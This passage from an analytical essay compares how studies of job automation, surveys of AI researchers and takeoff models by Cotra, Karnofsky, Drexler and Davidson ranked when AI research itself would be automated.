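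The text and the table disagree because Frey and Osborne based the text on an informal argument about data and methods and the table on a formal method, which was much worse in this case. The formal method used nine ratings, none of which reflects how much code exists to learn from or whether a computer can test the result. Frey and Osborne also labelled no computing occupation by hand, so the figures for programmers and developers come entirely from how their ratings compare with those of jobs like electrical engineer, lawyer and data entry clerk.

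### Why the method put research last

Frey and Osborne built their belief that creative work is hard to automate into the calculation twice. They labelled each of the three scientific occupations in their training data 0, meaning not automatable, and they chose originality as one of the ratings because they already considered creativity a bottleneck. Low-risk occupations averaged 51 for originality, against 32 for high-risk ones. A classifier trained on such labels and ratings will give most scientists a low risk of automation, whether or not their work is hard to automate.

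Frey and Osborne tested their classifier's accuracy by training it on a random half of the labelled occupations and using it to predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It averaged 0.894 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. This means that, given one occupation labelled automatable and another labelled not, it would rank the first as more automatable about nine times in ten. But the test used their own labels as the correct answers, so a high score shows only that they labelled jobs consistently. The score would have been just as high if they had been consistently wrong about creativity.

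Frey and Osborne treated their labels as noisy guesses at a truth that nobody could know until a job had been automated, so they let the final estimates depart from them. The classifier gave economists 43% and zoologists 30% despite their labels of 0, and surveyors only 38% despite a label of 1. This method can correct an odd label that doesn't fit with the others, but not a mistake that runs through all of them, such as the assumption that original work must be hard for machines.

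The assumption was understandable in 2013, when no computer could hold a convincing conversation or write a useful program from a description in English. But *The Future of Employment* reached its late date for research by asking people who worked on machine learning what they believed, then applying the answer to several hundred more occupations. Anyone who doubted these experts about creativity therefore had no reason to be persuaded by the 1.5%.

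### Exposure to language models

Ten years later, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used a much less demanding test than Frey and Osborne, who had tried to predict full automation, where no person is needed. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. They called a task "exposed" if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. An exposed task may still need a person, who could use the time saved to do twice as much. The score therefore doesn't distinguish between technology that helps workers and technology that replaces them.

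They applied this definition to 19,265 O\*NET tasks and used three measures, which differ in how much weight they give to tasks that need extra software. Suppose a chatbot alone would halve the time for two of an occupation's ten equally weighted tasks, and a chatbot with extra software would do so for another four. The lowest measure counts only the first two tasks and gives 20%. The highest counts all six and gives 60%. The main measure gives half weight to the four that need extra software, so the occupation scores 40%.

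By the main measure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed, whereas Frey and Osborne had found that automation would mainly threaten low-paid ones. Average exposure ranged from 6% in jobs that need almost no preparation, such as dishwashing, to 47% in jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree. It was slightly lower, at 43%, in jobs that need a master's degree or more, such as astronomy.

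Eloundou and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how each skill was related to exposure when the other skills were held constant. An occupation in which programming mattered most would be about 62 percentage points more exposed than an otherwise similar one in which it mattered least. In the same comparison, exposure would be 47 points higher for writing, 23 points lower for science, and 20 points lower for critical thinking.

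AI research requires programming, science and critical thinking. If the three figures are added together, an occupation that demanded all three skills would be about 20 points more exposed than one that demanded none. Programming accounts for all of the increase, and scientific reasoning reduces it. The same split between programmers and scientists appeared in 2013, but programming has since moved from the middle of the ranking to the top.

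The negative figure for science is weaker evidence about research than it may seem. Many occupations that use science also involve physical work in laboratories or with patients or animals, which a language model can't do. A regression on skills alone can't fully separate the effect of that work from the difficulty of scientific thinking. The results for mathematics, which needs no laboratory, were very different. Mathematical skill reduced exposure by 13 points on the lowest measure, where workers had only a chatbot, but increased it by 79 points on the highest, where they also had specially built software.

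Mathematicians scored 100% on the highest measure of exposure when people labelled the tasks, and 100% even on the lowest when GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, labelled them. Frey and Osborne had given mathematicians a 4.7% chance of automation. Both results could be right, because a language model might halve the time for every task in a mathematician's job, from searching the literature to checking a proof, while a mathematician might still be needed for each one. Eloundou and colleagues state that high exposure doesn't necessarily mean that the technology can fully automate an occupation's tasks.

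The labels came from the authors and from annotators who had reviewed language-model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the models well but mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. People and GPT-4 agreed in 81% of cases on whether a chatbot alone would halve the time for a task. But each considered only about 15% of tasks exposed in this way, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, and the correlation between their answers was 0.22. The correlation rose to 0.65 when they also counted tasks that need extra software. The broad pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the score of any single occupation. Eloundou and colleagues found it curious, for example, that barbers came out as fairly exposed.

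### Moravec's paradox as a scoring rule

Eloundou and colleagues scored what language models could do in 2023, perhaps with better software around them. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to score something more lasting, how automatable a task is in principle. Jacob Schaal, at the London School of Economics, based the index on Erdil's version of Moravec's paradox and had language models rate about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on four factors:

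- *Performance variance* is how much people differ at the task. Wide differences count as a sign that evolution has done little to optimise it.
- *Data abundance* is how much digital material exists for training an AI system to do it.
- *Tacit knowledge* is how much of the skill people can't put into words.
- *The algorithmic gap* is how far the brain is specially adapted to the task in ways that neural networks are not.

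Management, STEM and science occupations scored as the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. This nearly reverses the 2013 order, in which scientists and managers were near the low-risk end and most construction and farm work was in the middle or at high risk.

Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge was the main reason in 2003 for thinking that computers couldn't do analytic work, because a programmer can't write rules that nobody can state. In Schaal's index it is one of four considerations, since a machine that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state the rules. Tacit knowledge may still be an obstacle in research, where a scientist's sense of which experiment is worth running is hard to explain and leaves few examples to learn from. Schaal found that tacit knowledge rises with wages, and suggests that it may protect senior workers more than junior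 ones.

The index and the 2013 study reach opposite results but share a weakness, because each ranking depends on an assumption about which tasks are hard to automate. Schaal counts wide differences in people's skill at a task as a sign that the task is easy to automate, and names mathematics and coding as examples. That assumption necessarily moves technical occupations up the ranking. A reader who rejects Erdil's theory has little reason to accept the index's ranking, just as a reader who doubted that creativity was a bottleneck had little reason to accept the 2013 one.

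Schaal reports a correlation of 0.72 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, despite using completely different labelling instructions. The agreement is reassuring about the method but doesn't independently confirm the ranking of occupations. Both studies scored the same list of tasks, and language models supplied all of one set of labels and part of the other, so both sets may contain the same model errors about jobs. Schaal also found no positive relationship with the indices that economists built before language models. He calls this a possible "paradigm shift", but admits that the poor match between old and new indices "raises doubts about the entire research area".

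### Did the order really reverse?

The rankings reversed partly because the studies considered different technologies. Frey and Osborne considered robots as well as software, so they could rate dishwashing as a high-risk job. Eloundou and colleagues considered only language models and tools built on them, which don't do physical work. This difference alone would have moved physical jobs down the ranking, even if nobody had changed their mind about how easily scientists' work could be automated.

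The standard also became easier to meet. In 2013, an occupation got a 1 only if machines could do every task in it, so a single task they couldn't do was enough to keep a scientist's job from getting one. From 2023, each task that a machine could greatly speed up raised the score, and the other tasks added nothing. Research involves a lot of reading, writing and coding around a core of difficult decisions, so it looks far more exposed under the newer rule, though it might still look safe under the older one.

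The treatment of creativity did change in substance. In 2013, a job's need for originality counted directly against automation. The 2023 labellers could ignore whether a task was creative and consider only whether a language model would save time on it, so poets and other creative writers ranked among the most exposed occupations. Schaal went further and treated the fact that people find mathematics hard as a reason to expect it to be easy for machines.

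This change had begun before ChatGPT. Schaal recounts that in 2019 the economist Michael Webb compared the wording of patents with descriptions of job tasks and found that AI, unlike earlier automation, was aimed mainly at high-skilled work. Other measures from before 2023 suggested the opposite about wages, so language models did not overturn a settled view among economists.

Eloundou and colleagues tested how well earlier indices predicted their own exposure scores. With wages and the other indices held constant, moving from the bottom to the top of Frey and Osborne's scale lowered exposure by only about 4 percentage points. The two rankings are therefore nearly unrelated, rather than reversed, once these other factors are taken into account. The scientists' move stands out because they were so close to one end of Frey and Osborne's scale in 2013.

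The newer studies moved research from behind most office work to alongside it in the order of automation, but did not put it first. Mathematicians scored 100% on the highest measure, but so did tax preparers and web designers, and GPT-4 gave the same score to 86 occupations, including accountants, journalists and legal secretaries. These results give no reason to expect research to be fully automated before accounting.

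None of these economists observed machines taking over the jobs they scored. Autor and colleagues measured how the mix of tasks in the economy had changed, but their view that computers couldn't test hypotheses was a judgement, as were the hand labels of 2013 and GPT-4's ratings. The scores also have no dates attached, apart from the loose "decade or two".

Schaal cites a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in which use of the chatbot had a correlation above 0.7 with the 2023 exposure scores. The labellers evidently predicted well where people would find a language model useful. Schaal also cites work by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 13% relative fall in employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. The fall was especially large where AI automates work rather than helping people with it. This is consistent with AI replacing some junior workers, but it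 doesn't show that AI can do anyone's whole job, or that research jobs will disappear before others.

Scoring individual tasks may be a poor way to judge how far research in particular can be automated. Eloundou and colleagues concede that if an occupation can't be broken down into tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". If choosing what to investigate were one of twenty equally weighted tasks on a scientist's list, a machine that could do all the others would score 95%, even though those tasks are worth little if the scientist has chosen badly. Epoch AI has since used its own labels for research tasks to argue that whole research jobs will be automated late.

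## What AI researchers expected of their own job, 2016 to 2024

Frey and Osborne labelled occupations with help from machine-learning researchers at a single meeting. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since surveyed thousands of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, about when machines will be able to do various tasks and jobs, including the job of AI researcher. The first three rounds used almost identical questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so their answers can be compared fairly directly.

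### How the survey turns opinions into dates

For the 2016 round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

Grace and colleagues asked about timing in two ways. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching a milestone. Others gave the chance that machines would reach it within 10, 25 and 50 years. The team then fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

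This date is unstable when respondents disagree widely. Suppose half of them are sure that machines will do a job within 20 years, and the other half are sure it will take at least 100. The average curve then stays at 50% from year 20 to year 100, so a few extra answers on either side could move the published date by decades.

### AI researchers came last in 2016

Respondents gave machines an even chance of driving trucks by 2027, working in retail by 2031 and performing surgery by 2053. They were asked to count a job as automatable once machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, even if no one used the machines. They expected the fourth job on the list, AI researcher, to become automatable much later than the other three.

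The table shows the number of years from 2016 until a 50% chance of automation, grouped by where respondents took their first degree. The last column compares the 2022 and 2023 rounds with 2016.

| Job | Europe | North America | Asia | Later rounds, against 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 | Later |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 | Later |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 | Later |
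| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 | Earlier |
| All jobs | 131 | 169 | 104 | Later in 2022, earlier in 2023 |

Respondents in every region expected AI research to be the last of the four jobs to be automated, at least 34 years after any of the others. The exact dates are much less reliable than the order. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected all jobs to be automated five years before AI research, which is impossible because "all jobs" includes AI research.

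The 2016 respondents also estimated when machines would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, and they expected the most intellectual ones to take longest. They expected machines to need 43 years to think of and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. Winning the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, would take 34 years, and writing a bestselling novel or story would take 33.

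Respondents expected machines to write simple programs much sooner, with short Python programs for tasks such as sorting a list coming in 8 years. They expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant even sooner, in less than 6 years.

### The dates moved, and research moved most

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues instead of two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives its main dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

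All four rounds include forecast dates for two general milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines can do the same for every occupation.

| Even chance of | 2016 round | 2022 round | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
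| Full automation of labor | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

The date by which researchers expected machine intelligence hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. A separate survey in late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also gave 2060 for a similar milestone. The expected date moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

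In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compare the later rounds with 2016. The expected automation dates for truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons had all moved later, and only the date for AI researchers had moved earlier. This was already true in the 2022 round, which closed in August, three months before ChatGPT appeared. All four dates then moved earlier in 2023. The date for AI researchers moved by more than the 13 years for machine intelligence, but by less than the 48 years for full automation.

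Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. The three were publishable mathematics, the Putnam competition and bestselling fiction, which respondents had put furthest away in 2016. Publishable mathematics went from 43 years away to 22, and the Putnam from 34 to less than ten. Laundry, which respondents in 2016 expected robots to master by about 2022, was among the tasks that moved later.

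Some of this change may be due to chance. Only 27 to 45 people gave a date for each of those three tasks in 2016, and extreme results from small samples are usually less extreme when the question is repeated. But the shifts are large, and they match the answers to the separate question about AI researchers. The profession seems to have begun to doubt that intellectual work would be especially hard to automate.

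In 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT's release, AI researchers still expected their own job to be automated well after those of truck drivers and salespeople. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and sorted the answers by O\*NET's job families. Computer and mathematical jobs led with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners and technicians with 56, managers with 49, and arts, media and sport with 39. Respondents had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have made them think of their own field.

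Portfolio's account of the 2024 round has no dates for particular jobs, so it can't settle whether AI researchers still came last by then.

### The order inside AI research

The 2023 round added several tasks that AI researchers do themselves. Respondents gave even odds that by 2028 an AI system could, without help, download a language model and fine-tune it, meaning train it further for some purpose. They gave the same odds that AI could replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper within 12 years, and that it could do the research for such a paper and write it within 19 years.

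This order, engineering, then replication, then original research, is close to the one in takeoff models that begin with automated coding. The respondents differed from the modellers on when AI research would be automated relative to other work. They expected that a robot would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, two years before a machine could produce a good machine-learning paper.

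Writing a paper is also only part of a researcher's job, so someone could reasonably expect a machine to write one excellent paper in 2042 and still doubt that it could replace the person who chooses a research direction and supervises students. The answers about machines that can do everything are harder to defend.

### Every task, but not every job

In 2023 respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but not at every occupation until 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap was more than 60 years in each of the first three survey rounds, and still 56 years in 2024.

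The contradiction extends to AI research. In 2016, respondents expected machines to do every task better than people by 2061. An AI researcher's job includes tasks such as designing experiments and judging ideas, yet no region expected machines to do that job before about 2096. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expected AI systems to do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two human generations while the world stayed normal. The question is fair, but probably few respondents had thought about it, because most answered only one of the two sets of questions.

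Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Respondents asked about occupations may have imagined physical work more vividly, or ignored the instruction to leave adoption aside. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question also came after questions about several specific jobs, and thinking through those may have made full automation seem further off.

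Whatever the cause, the task answers imply that machines could do AI research by 2047 at the latest and that the late dates for AI researchers are a mistake, whereas the job answers imply that research will be among the last jobs to be automated. Neither set supports the research-first view, because a deadline for every task doesn't show which tasks will be automated early.

The dates also depended heavily on how the question was asked. In 2023, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally. This is a serious problem for estimating dates but less so for the order of milestones, since each person answered in one way throughout and the bias pushes every milestone in the same direction.

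### Did respondents overrate their own work?

AI researchers know the difficulties of their own job better than those of other jobs. They have watched experiments fail for reasons that nobody had written down, but may picture a salesperson's day as a series of simple questions from customers. This would lead them to predict automation too late for their own job or too early for others. By 2022 they had moved their predictions for truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons later, which is some evidence that they had underestimated how hard those jobs are to automate.

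But professional pride can't explain the whole ranking, because the same researchers thought that automating novel writing and pure mathematics was decades away. Like many earlier forecasters, they seem to have assumed that intellectually demanding work would be automated last.

A better test would ask surgeons and shop managers to rank the same jobs. It would also include more jobs, because AI Impacts asked for automation dates for only four named occupations, none of them ordinary office work. An AI researcher who expected research to be automated after truck driving, shop work and surgery might still have expected it before accounting.

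Non-response is a smaller worry, at least for 2016. Grace and colleagues looked up 399 researchers who had ignored the invitation. These researchers were somewhat more eminent than those who replied, averaging 4,528 citations and 11 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and just under 9 years. But among respondents, neither citations nor seniority predicted when people expected high-level machine intelligence.

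### The coding forecasts in hindsight

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published in 2026, objects that experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI. However, they do have a short track record of predicting how well AI can code.

In 2016, respondents forecast that AI would be able to write simple Python programs by about 2024. ChatGPT could write a sorting program on request when OpenAI released it in late 2022, so they were perhaps two years too cautious. ChatGPT may not strictly count, because the forecast was for a system that worked from a specification and a few examples, and ChatGPT had learned from a vast amount of existing code, but the forecast was fairly good either way.

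The 2023 respondents gave even odds that AI could build an entire payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. By Anthropic's count, AI was already writing most of the company's code in 2026, so this milestone probably arrived early too. Later forecasts for the simplest tasks can't be used for this comparison, because AI Impacts kept tasks in the survey even if machines could already do them. Its method fits a curve that starts at the date of the survey, so even those tasks get a future date.

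Later accounts sometimes exaggerate how badly experts misjudged programming. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the 2026 panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence lists software development and mathematics among the fields "believed to be beyond [AI's] reach". That fits the 2016 survey answers on mathematics fairly well, but respondents expected AI to do simple programming within a decade. They had no reason to connect this with their own job. The survey had no milestone between writing a sorting program and replacing an AI researcher, and respondents placed the two roughly a century apart.

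Forecasts about code have remained cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in April 2026. The survey asked for predictions of the longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours by 2030. These answers imply that the record would double in about eight months and then take years to double again. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, expected 8 hours by 2028.

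### Whose expectations had reversed?

As of October 2023, AI researchers as a whole did not expect AI research to be automated first. They expected it to be automated sooner than they had before, with coding automated before the rest of the work, but they still expected machines to drive trucks and sell goods long before they replaced AI researchers.

Respondents took the feedback loop seriously. Grace and colleagues asked them about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly right. But the question was about the period after high-level machine intelligence, so respondents could accept the argument, as they could Good's, and still expect research to be automated last.

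By 2025 some leading researchers expected automation to come in a different order. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them at universities and at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding and mathematics and eventually at AI development itself. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

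These interviews are weak evidence that views in the wider field had changed. The twenty-five interviewees were prominent people, not a representative sample of the profession, and a sequence from coding to AI development doesn't show when accounting or truck driving would be automated relative to either.

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 round of its survey, and about 10% of recipients replied. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds the people it invites. If the view that AI research will be automated first is most common inside those companies, a survey of conference authors could keep missing it.

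## How research-first entered the takeoff models, 2020 to 2023

In 2023 most AI researchers still expected their own job to be automated late, but a few forecasters had already come to expect it early. Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Tom Davidson all worked at Open Philanthropy and built on one another's forecasts. In 2020 Cotra was trying to forecast when a single machine would be able to do nearly everything. Three years later Davidson had modelled the whole takeoff, with AI automating AI R&D before the wider economy.

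### One model for nearly every task

Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, forecasts when developers will be able to afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* breaks her method into three parts. Cotra estimated how much computation training such a model would take with 2020 algorithms. She assumed that better algorithms would lower this requirement at a steady rate. She also projected how much computation the largest training run would use as chips got cheaper and budgets grew. Developers can afford the model once this projected amount reaches the requirement.

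The training requirement was the most uncertain part, and Cotra based it largely on estimates of how much computation the human brain does. In simplified form, it is

*C* = *F* × *H* × *D*

where *F* is the computation the model uses for each second of thinking, *D* is the number of training examples and *H* is the "horizon", the number of seconds the model has to think about each example. For a language model that predicts the next word, *H* is about one second. If each example were a project lasting a month, *H* would be over two million seconds, and training would take over two million times as much computation.

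Cotra thought a transformative model would probably need a fairly long horizon, because it would have to learn new skills efficiently. A developer might have to train it on thousands of cases of learning something unfamiliar, such as a new kind of mathematics, and each case could take as long as a person needs to learn the same thing. This raised her median estimate of the horizon to several hours.

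Cotra's report implies that useful office work would be automated first and that research would come with the last, most expensive model, although she wasn't trying to establish an order. She accepted that models trained with short horizons could do a lot of economically useful work, but she pictured the transformative model as able to do almost everything a remote worker can do, above all scientific research.

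Cotra's forecast gave AI research no special role. She extrapolated simple trends in algorithms, chips and spending, so a machine that could do only AI research would not have changed her date. She put the chance of transformative AI at about 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her report with predicting the AI boom, but describes a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible.

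In 2021 Karnofsky named PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", as the capability he thought mattered most. PASTA would do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He thought it might be narrower than general intelligence but would still be enough to transform the world. This departed from Good's argument, which starts from a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity.

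PASTA covers the whole of science. In Karnofsky's account, automating science gives the world vastly more scientists, and they speed up every technology, including AI. A system that could improve AI models but couldn't do research in chemistry or medicine wouldn't qualify as PASTA.

### Drexler's earlier alternative

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had already argued that automating AI development need not wait for one general machine. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treated AI development as a collection of tasks that specialised tools could take over piece by piece. Each tool would speed up the research that produces the next, while people continued to direct the work.

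This feedback loop does not involve a machine that rewrites itself. He expected a wide range of AI abilities to come as many separate services, including one that would develop new services. AI research is automated before general intelligence arrives, not after it as in Good's version, and this automation helps to produce those abilities.

Drexler explained how AI research could be automated, but this doesn't settle whether it would happen before or after the automation of accountancy or law. The same tools might automate all three at once. Still, his account removed the main reason for expecting AI research to be automated late, which was the belief that only a machine with all of a researcher's abilities could make a difference to it.

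*Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines* applies similar reasoning to coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined takeoff as the period between human-level and superhuman AI. The essay puts the start of takeoff much earlier, at the first AI that meaningfully helps people do AI research, for example by getting somebody unstuck on the design of a neural network. People stay involved throughout, and the help gradually becomes more useful. On this definition, a takeoff can begin while AI is still bad at most jobs.

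### Cotra lowers the bar

Cotra published revised forecasts in August 2022. Her most important reason for the change was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. She now thought it would be enough for a model to automate most of the tasks in machine-learning research and engineering, provided this made AI progress many times faster. Previously, she had thought a model would have to do nearly everything a remote worker can do.

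Her earlier chain of events started with the automation of science, but the new one starts with the automation of AI R&D. That leads to much better AI, which then automates science and much else. AI research comes first because it helps produce the AI that automates the rest.

Cotra illustrated the difference with round numbers. Suppose human researchers would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist. With AI developers that made progress ten times as fast, they would need only one. A forecaster waiting for the AI scientist should therefore watch for the AI developer, since the scientist would follow soon afterwards.

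The arithmetic holds only if everything in those ten years speeds up. If half the time went on something that AI developers couldn't hurry, such as waiting for large training runs to finish, the total would be five and a half years. The AI developer would still come first, but its arrival would be much less dramatic.

Cotra gave two reasons why the AI developer should be easier to build. First, automating one field is easier than automating all of them, so a smaller model might be enough. Second, AI development suits short-horizon training, which makes *H* smaller in the formula above. Models can learn from an enormous number of coding examples, including public code, companies' private code and recordings of what software engineers type. Developers can also generate more code with slightly smaller models.

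She added a less obvious point, that most of the reasoning behind a program is in some sense visible in the program itself, while a paper about a biology experiment leaves out much of the thought and trial and error that produced the result. A model trained on finished work can therefore learn more about how to program than about how to do biology. This is a reason to expect AI research to be automated before other sciences, and it does not follow from the contrast between reasoning and moving in Moravec's paradox.

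Cotra also stopped thinking that the first transformative models had to be efficient learners. She still expected AI to become good at learning new skills eventually, but she now thought coding models would probably greatly accelerate AI research first, even if they learned inefficiently and worked on problems close to their training data. She therefore gave significant weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain would be enough for transformative AI, without long-horizon training.

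| Transformative AI | 2020 forecast | August 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which the chance reaches 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Year by which the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2040 |

These dates are not strictly comparable, because an easier milestone should arrive sooner anyway. Cotra also changed her mind for reasons unrelated to the order of automation. She had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and AI had beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks. She didn't calculate how much each reason contributed to the ten-year shift in her median.

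### A change of argument more than of evidence

AI research gained its new place in Cotra's forecast mostly because she reconsidered what would be enough to transform the world. She reported little new evidence that models could learn long tasks without much training compute, and she was surprised that companies hadn't made more commercial use of language models. When a reader asked what she had expected, one of her examples was a coding assistant that excited people more than Codex, OpenAI's coding model, seemed to. The research-first view entered this forecast three months before ChatGPT was released and before coding tools had become impressive, so it is hard to dismiss as a reaction to a popular product.

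The view also rested on untested assumptions. Cotra acknowledged social pressures on her judgement in both directions. Most people around her already believed in short timelines, and she had constantly heard that hers were too long but hardly ever that they were too short. She also recognised that a large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which could have made her change her mind too slowly.

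Readers raised two objections that bear directly on AI research. The first was that computing power, as well as human labour, limits progress. Two of the benchmark results that had surprised forecasters came from fairly simple techniques combined with huge amounts of computation. Automating the human work in such a project would not make the computers faster.

This is a strong objection to a manyfold acceleration, but it barely affects the order of automation. If AI could do everything AI researchers do, their work would be automated even if progress were still limited by chip supply. Cotra's argument also depends on the acceleration, because she counted AI R&D automation as transformative only if it made progress much faster.

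The second objection was about what coding models could discover. Cotra had pointed out that machine learning offers a clear-cut set of things to search through, such as small changes to a model's architecture or training. A reader accepted that automated search would find improvements there, but suspected that most would be easy ones. Inventing a much more efficient way to learn is a less well-defined search, closer to research in other sciences. If an AI scientist requires such an invention, expert programming might not be enough to build one.

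Cotra didn't expect one sudden breakthrough. In reply to another reader, she said that coding models already automated small parts of a machine-learning researcher's work, and that later models would take over more complex parts, perhaps rapidly. This is close to Drexler's account. Forecasting it requires a different kind of model from Bio Anchors, which estimates when a single machine will arrive and so can't show what partly capable machines do before then.

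### Davidson's model of the stages in between

In his 2023 model, Davidson defines takeoff as the period from "20%-AI" to "100%-AI", named after the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. Even 20%-AI would be a big change. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so automating a fifth of that work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

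The length of the takeoff depends on how quickly developers improve their systems and how much harder it is to build AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson measures this difficulty in effective compute. His best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, AI that can do 20% of the tasks would require 10³² operations and AI that can do all of them would require 10³⁶, which is 10,000 times as many.

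Open Philanthropy's summary of the work shows how thin the evidence is for a 10,000-fold gap in training computation between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that closing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or about 90,000 times as much computation. Brain size suggests a smaller gap. In people, a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points, which extrapolates "heroically" to about 120 extra points for a brain ten times as large. A model ten times as large would need about 100 times as much computation to train. Davidson considered anything from a tenfold gap to a 100-million-fold gap plausible.

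Developers cross the gap by improving algorithms, buying better chips and spending more. These three factors multiply, so a simple way to estimate how long the takeoff lasts is to add their growth rates. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold, it takes eight years to grow 10,000-fold.

Davidson then lets AI contribute to its own improvement. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of the tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy. Software and chips then improve faster, and a richer economy can spend more on training. Cotra had treated this progress as a set of trends that AI didn't affect. With the same estimates of what it takes to train AGI, Davidson's median date is 2043, compared with 2053 in Bio Anchors. About six of those ten years come from the help of AI systems that can do only some tasks.

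### Why AI R&D should go first

Davidson assumes in his simulation that research will be automated first, by giving software and hardware research slightly lower training requirements than the rest of the economy. The case for that order therefore depends on his reasons for assuming it rather than on the simulation's results.

Some of the reasons concern what AI can do. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* points out that there is a lot of data for writing code, that AI R&D mostly doesn't involve handling physical objects, and that AI was already helping with the work. The other reasons concern where researchers will put their effort and how easily they can put AI to use. AI researchers know their own tasks best, so they will tend to automate those first. They face less regulation when they introduce AI into their own work, and don't have to persuade customers to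 buy it. AI R&D will also be extremely valuable once developers are close to building AI that matches people at everything, so they will have a strong incentive to automate it.

These reasons support different parts of the order. AI research involves little physical work, which is a reason to expect it to be automated before plumbing. This applies even though Davidson counts only cognitive tasks, because he includes what a plumber sees and decides from second to second. Accountancy is also desk work, but few AI researchers have ever audited a company, so their familiarity with their own work is the reason to put research ahead of accountancy.

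The data on code is probably the best reason to assume a lower training requirement for AI R&D, but it applies mainly to programming. Davidson lists features that make a task easier for AI than for people: feedback comes quickly, training data is plentiful, answers are easier to check than to produce, and mistakes do little harm. Writing a small program has all of these features, while choosing a research direction for the next two years has almost none. A single requirement for all of AI R&D therefore hides a large difference between its parts.

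Davidson's simulation also doesn't fully match this argument, because it includes software and computing power as inputs to AI development, but not data. If a shortage of suitable data held back research judgement while code remained abundant, the simulation would not show it and would keep automating the next tasks as effective compute rose.

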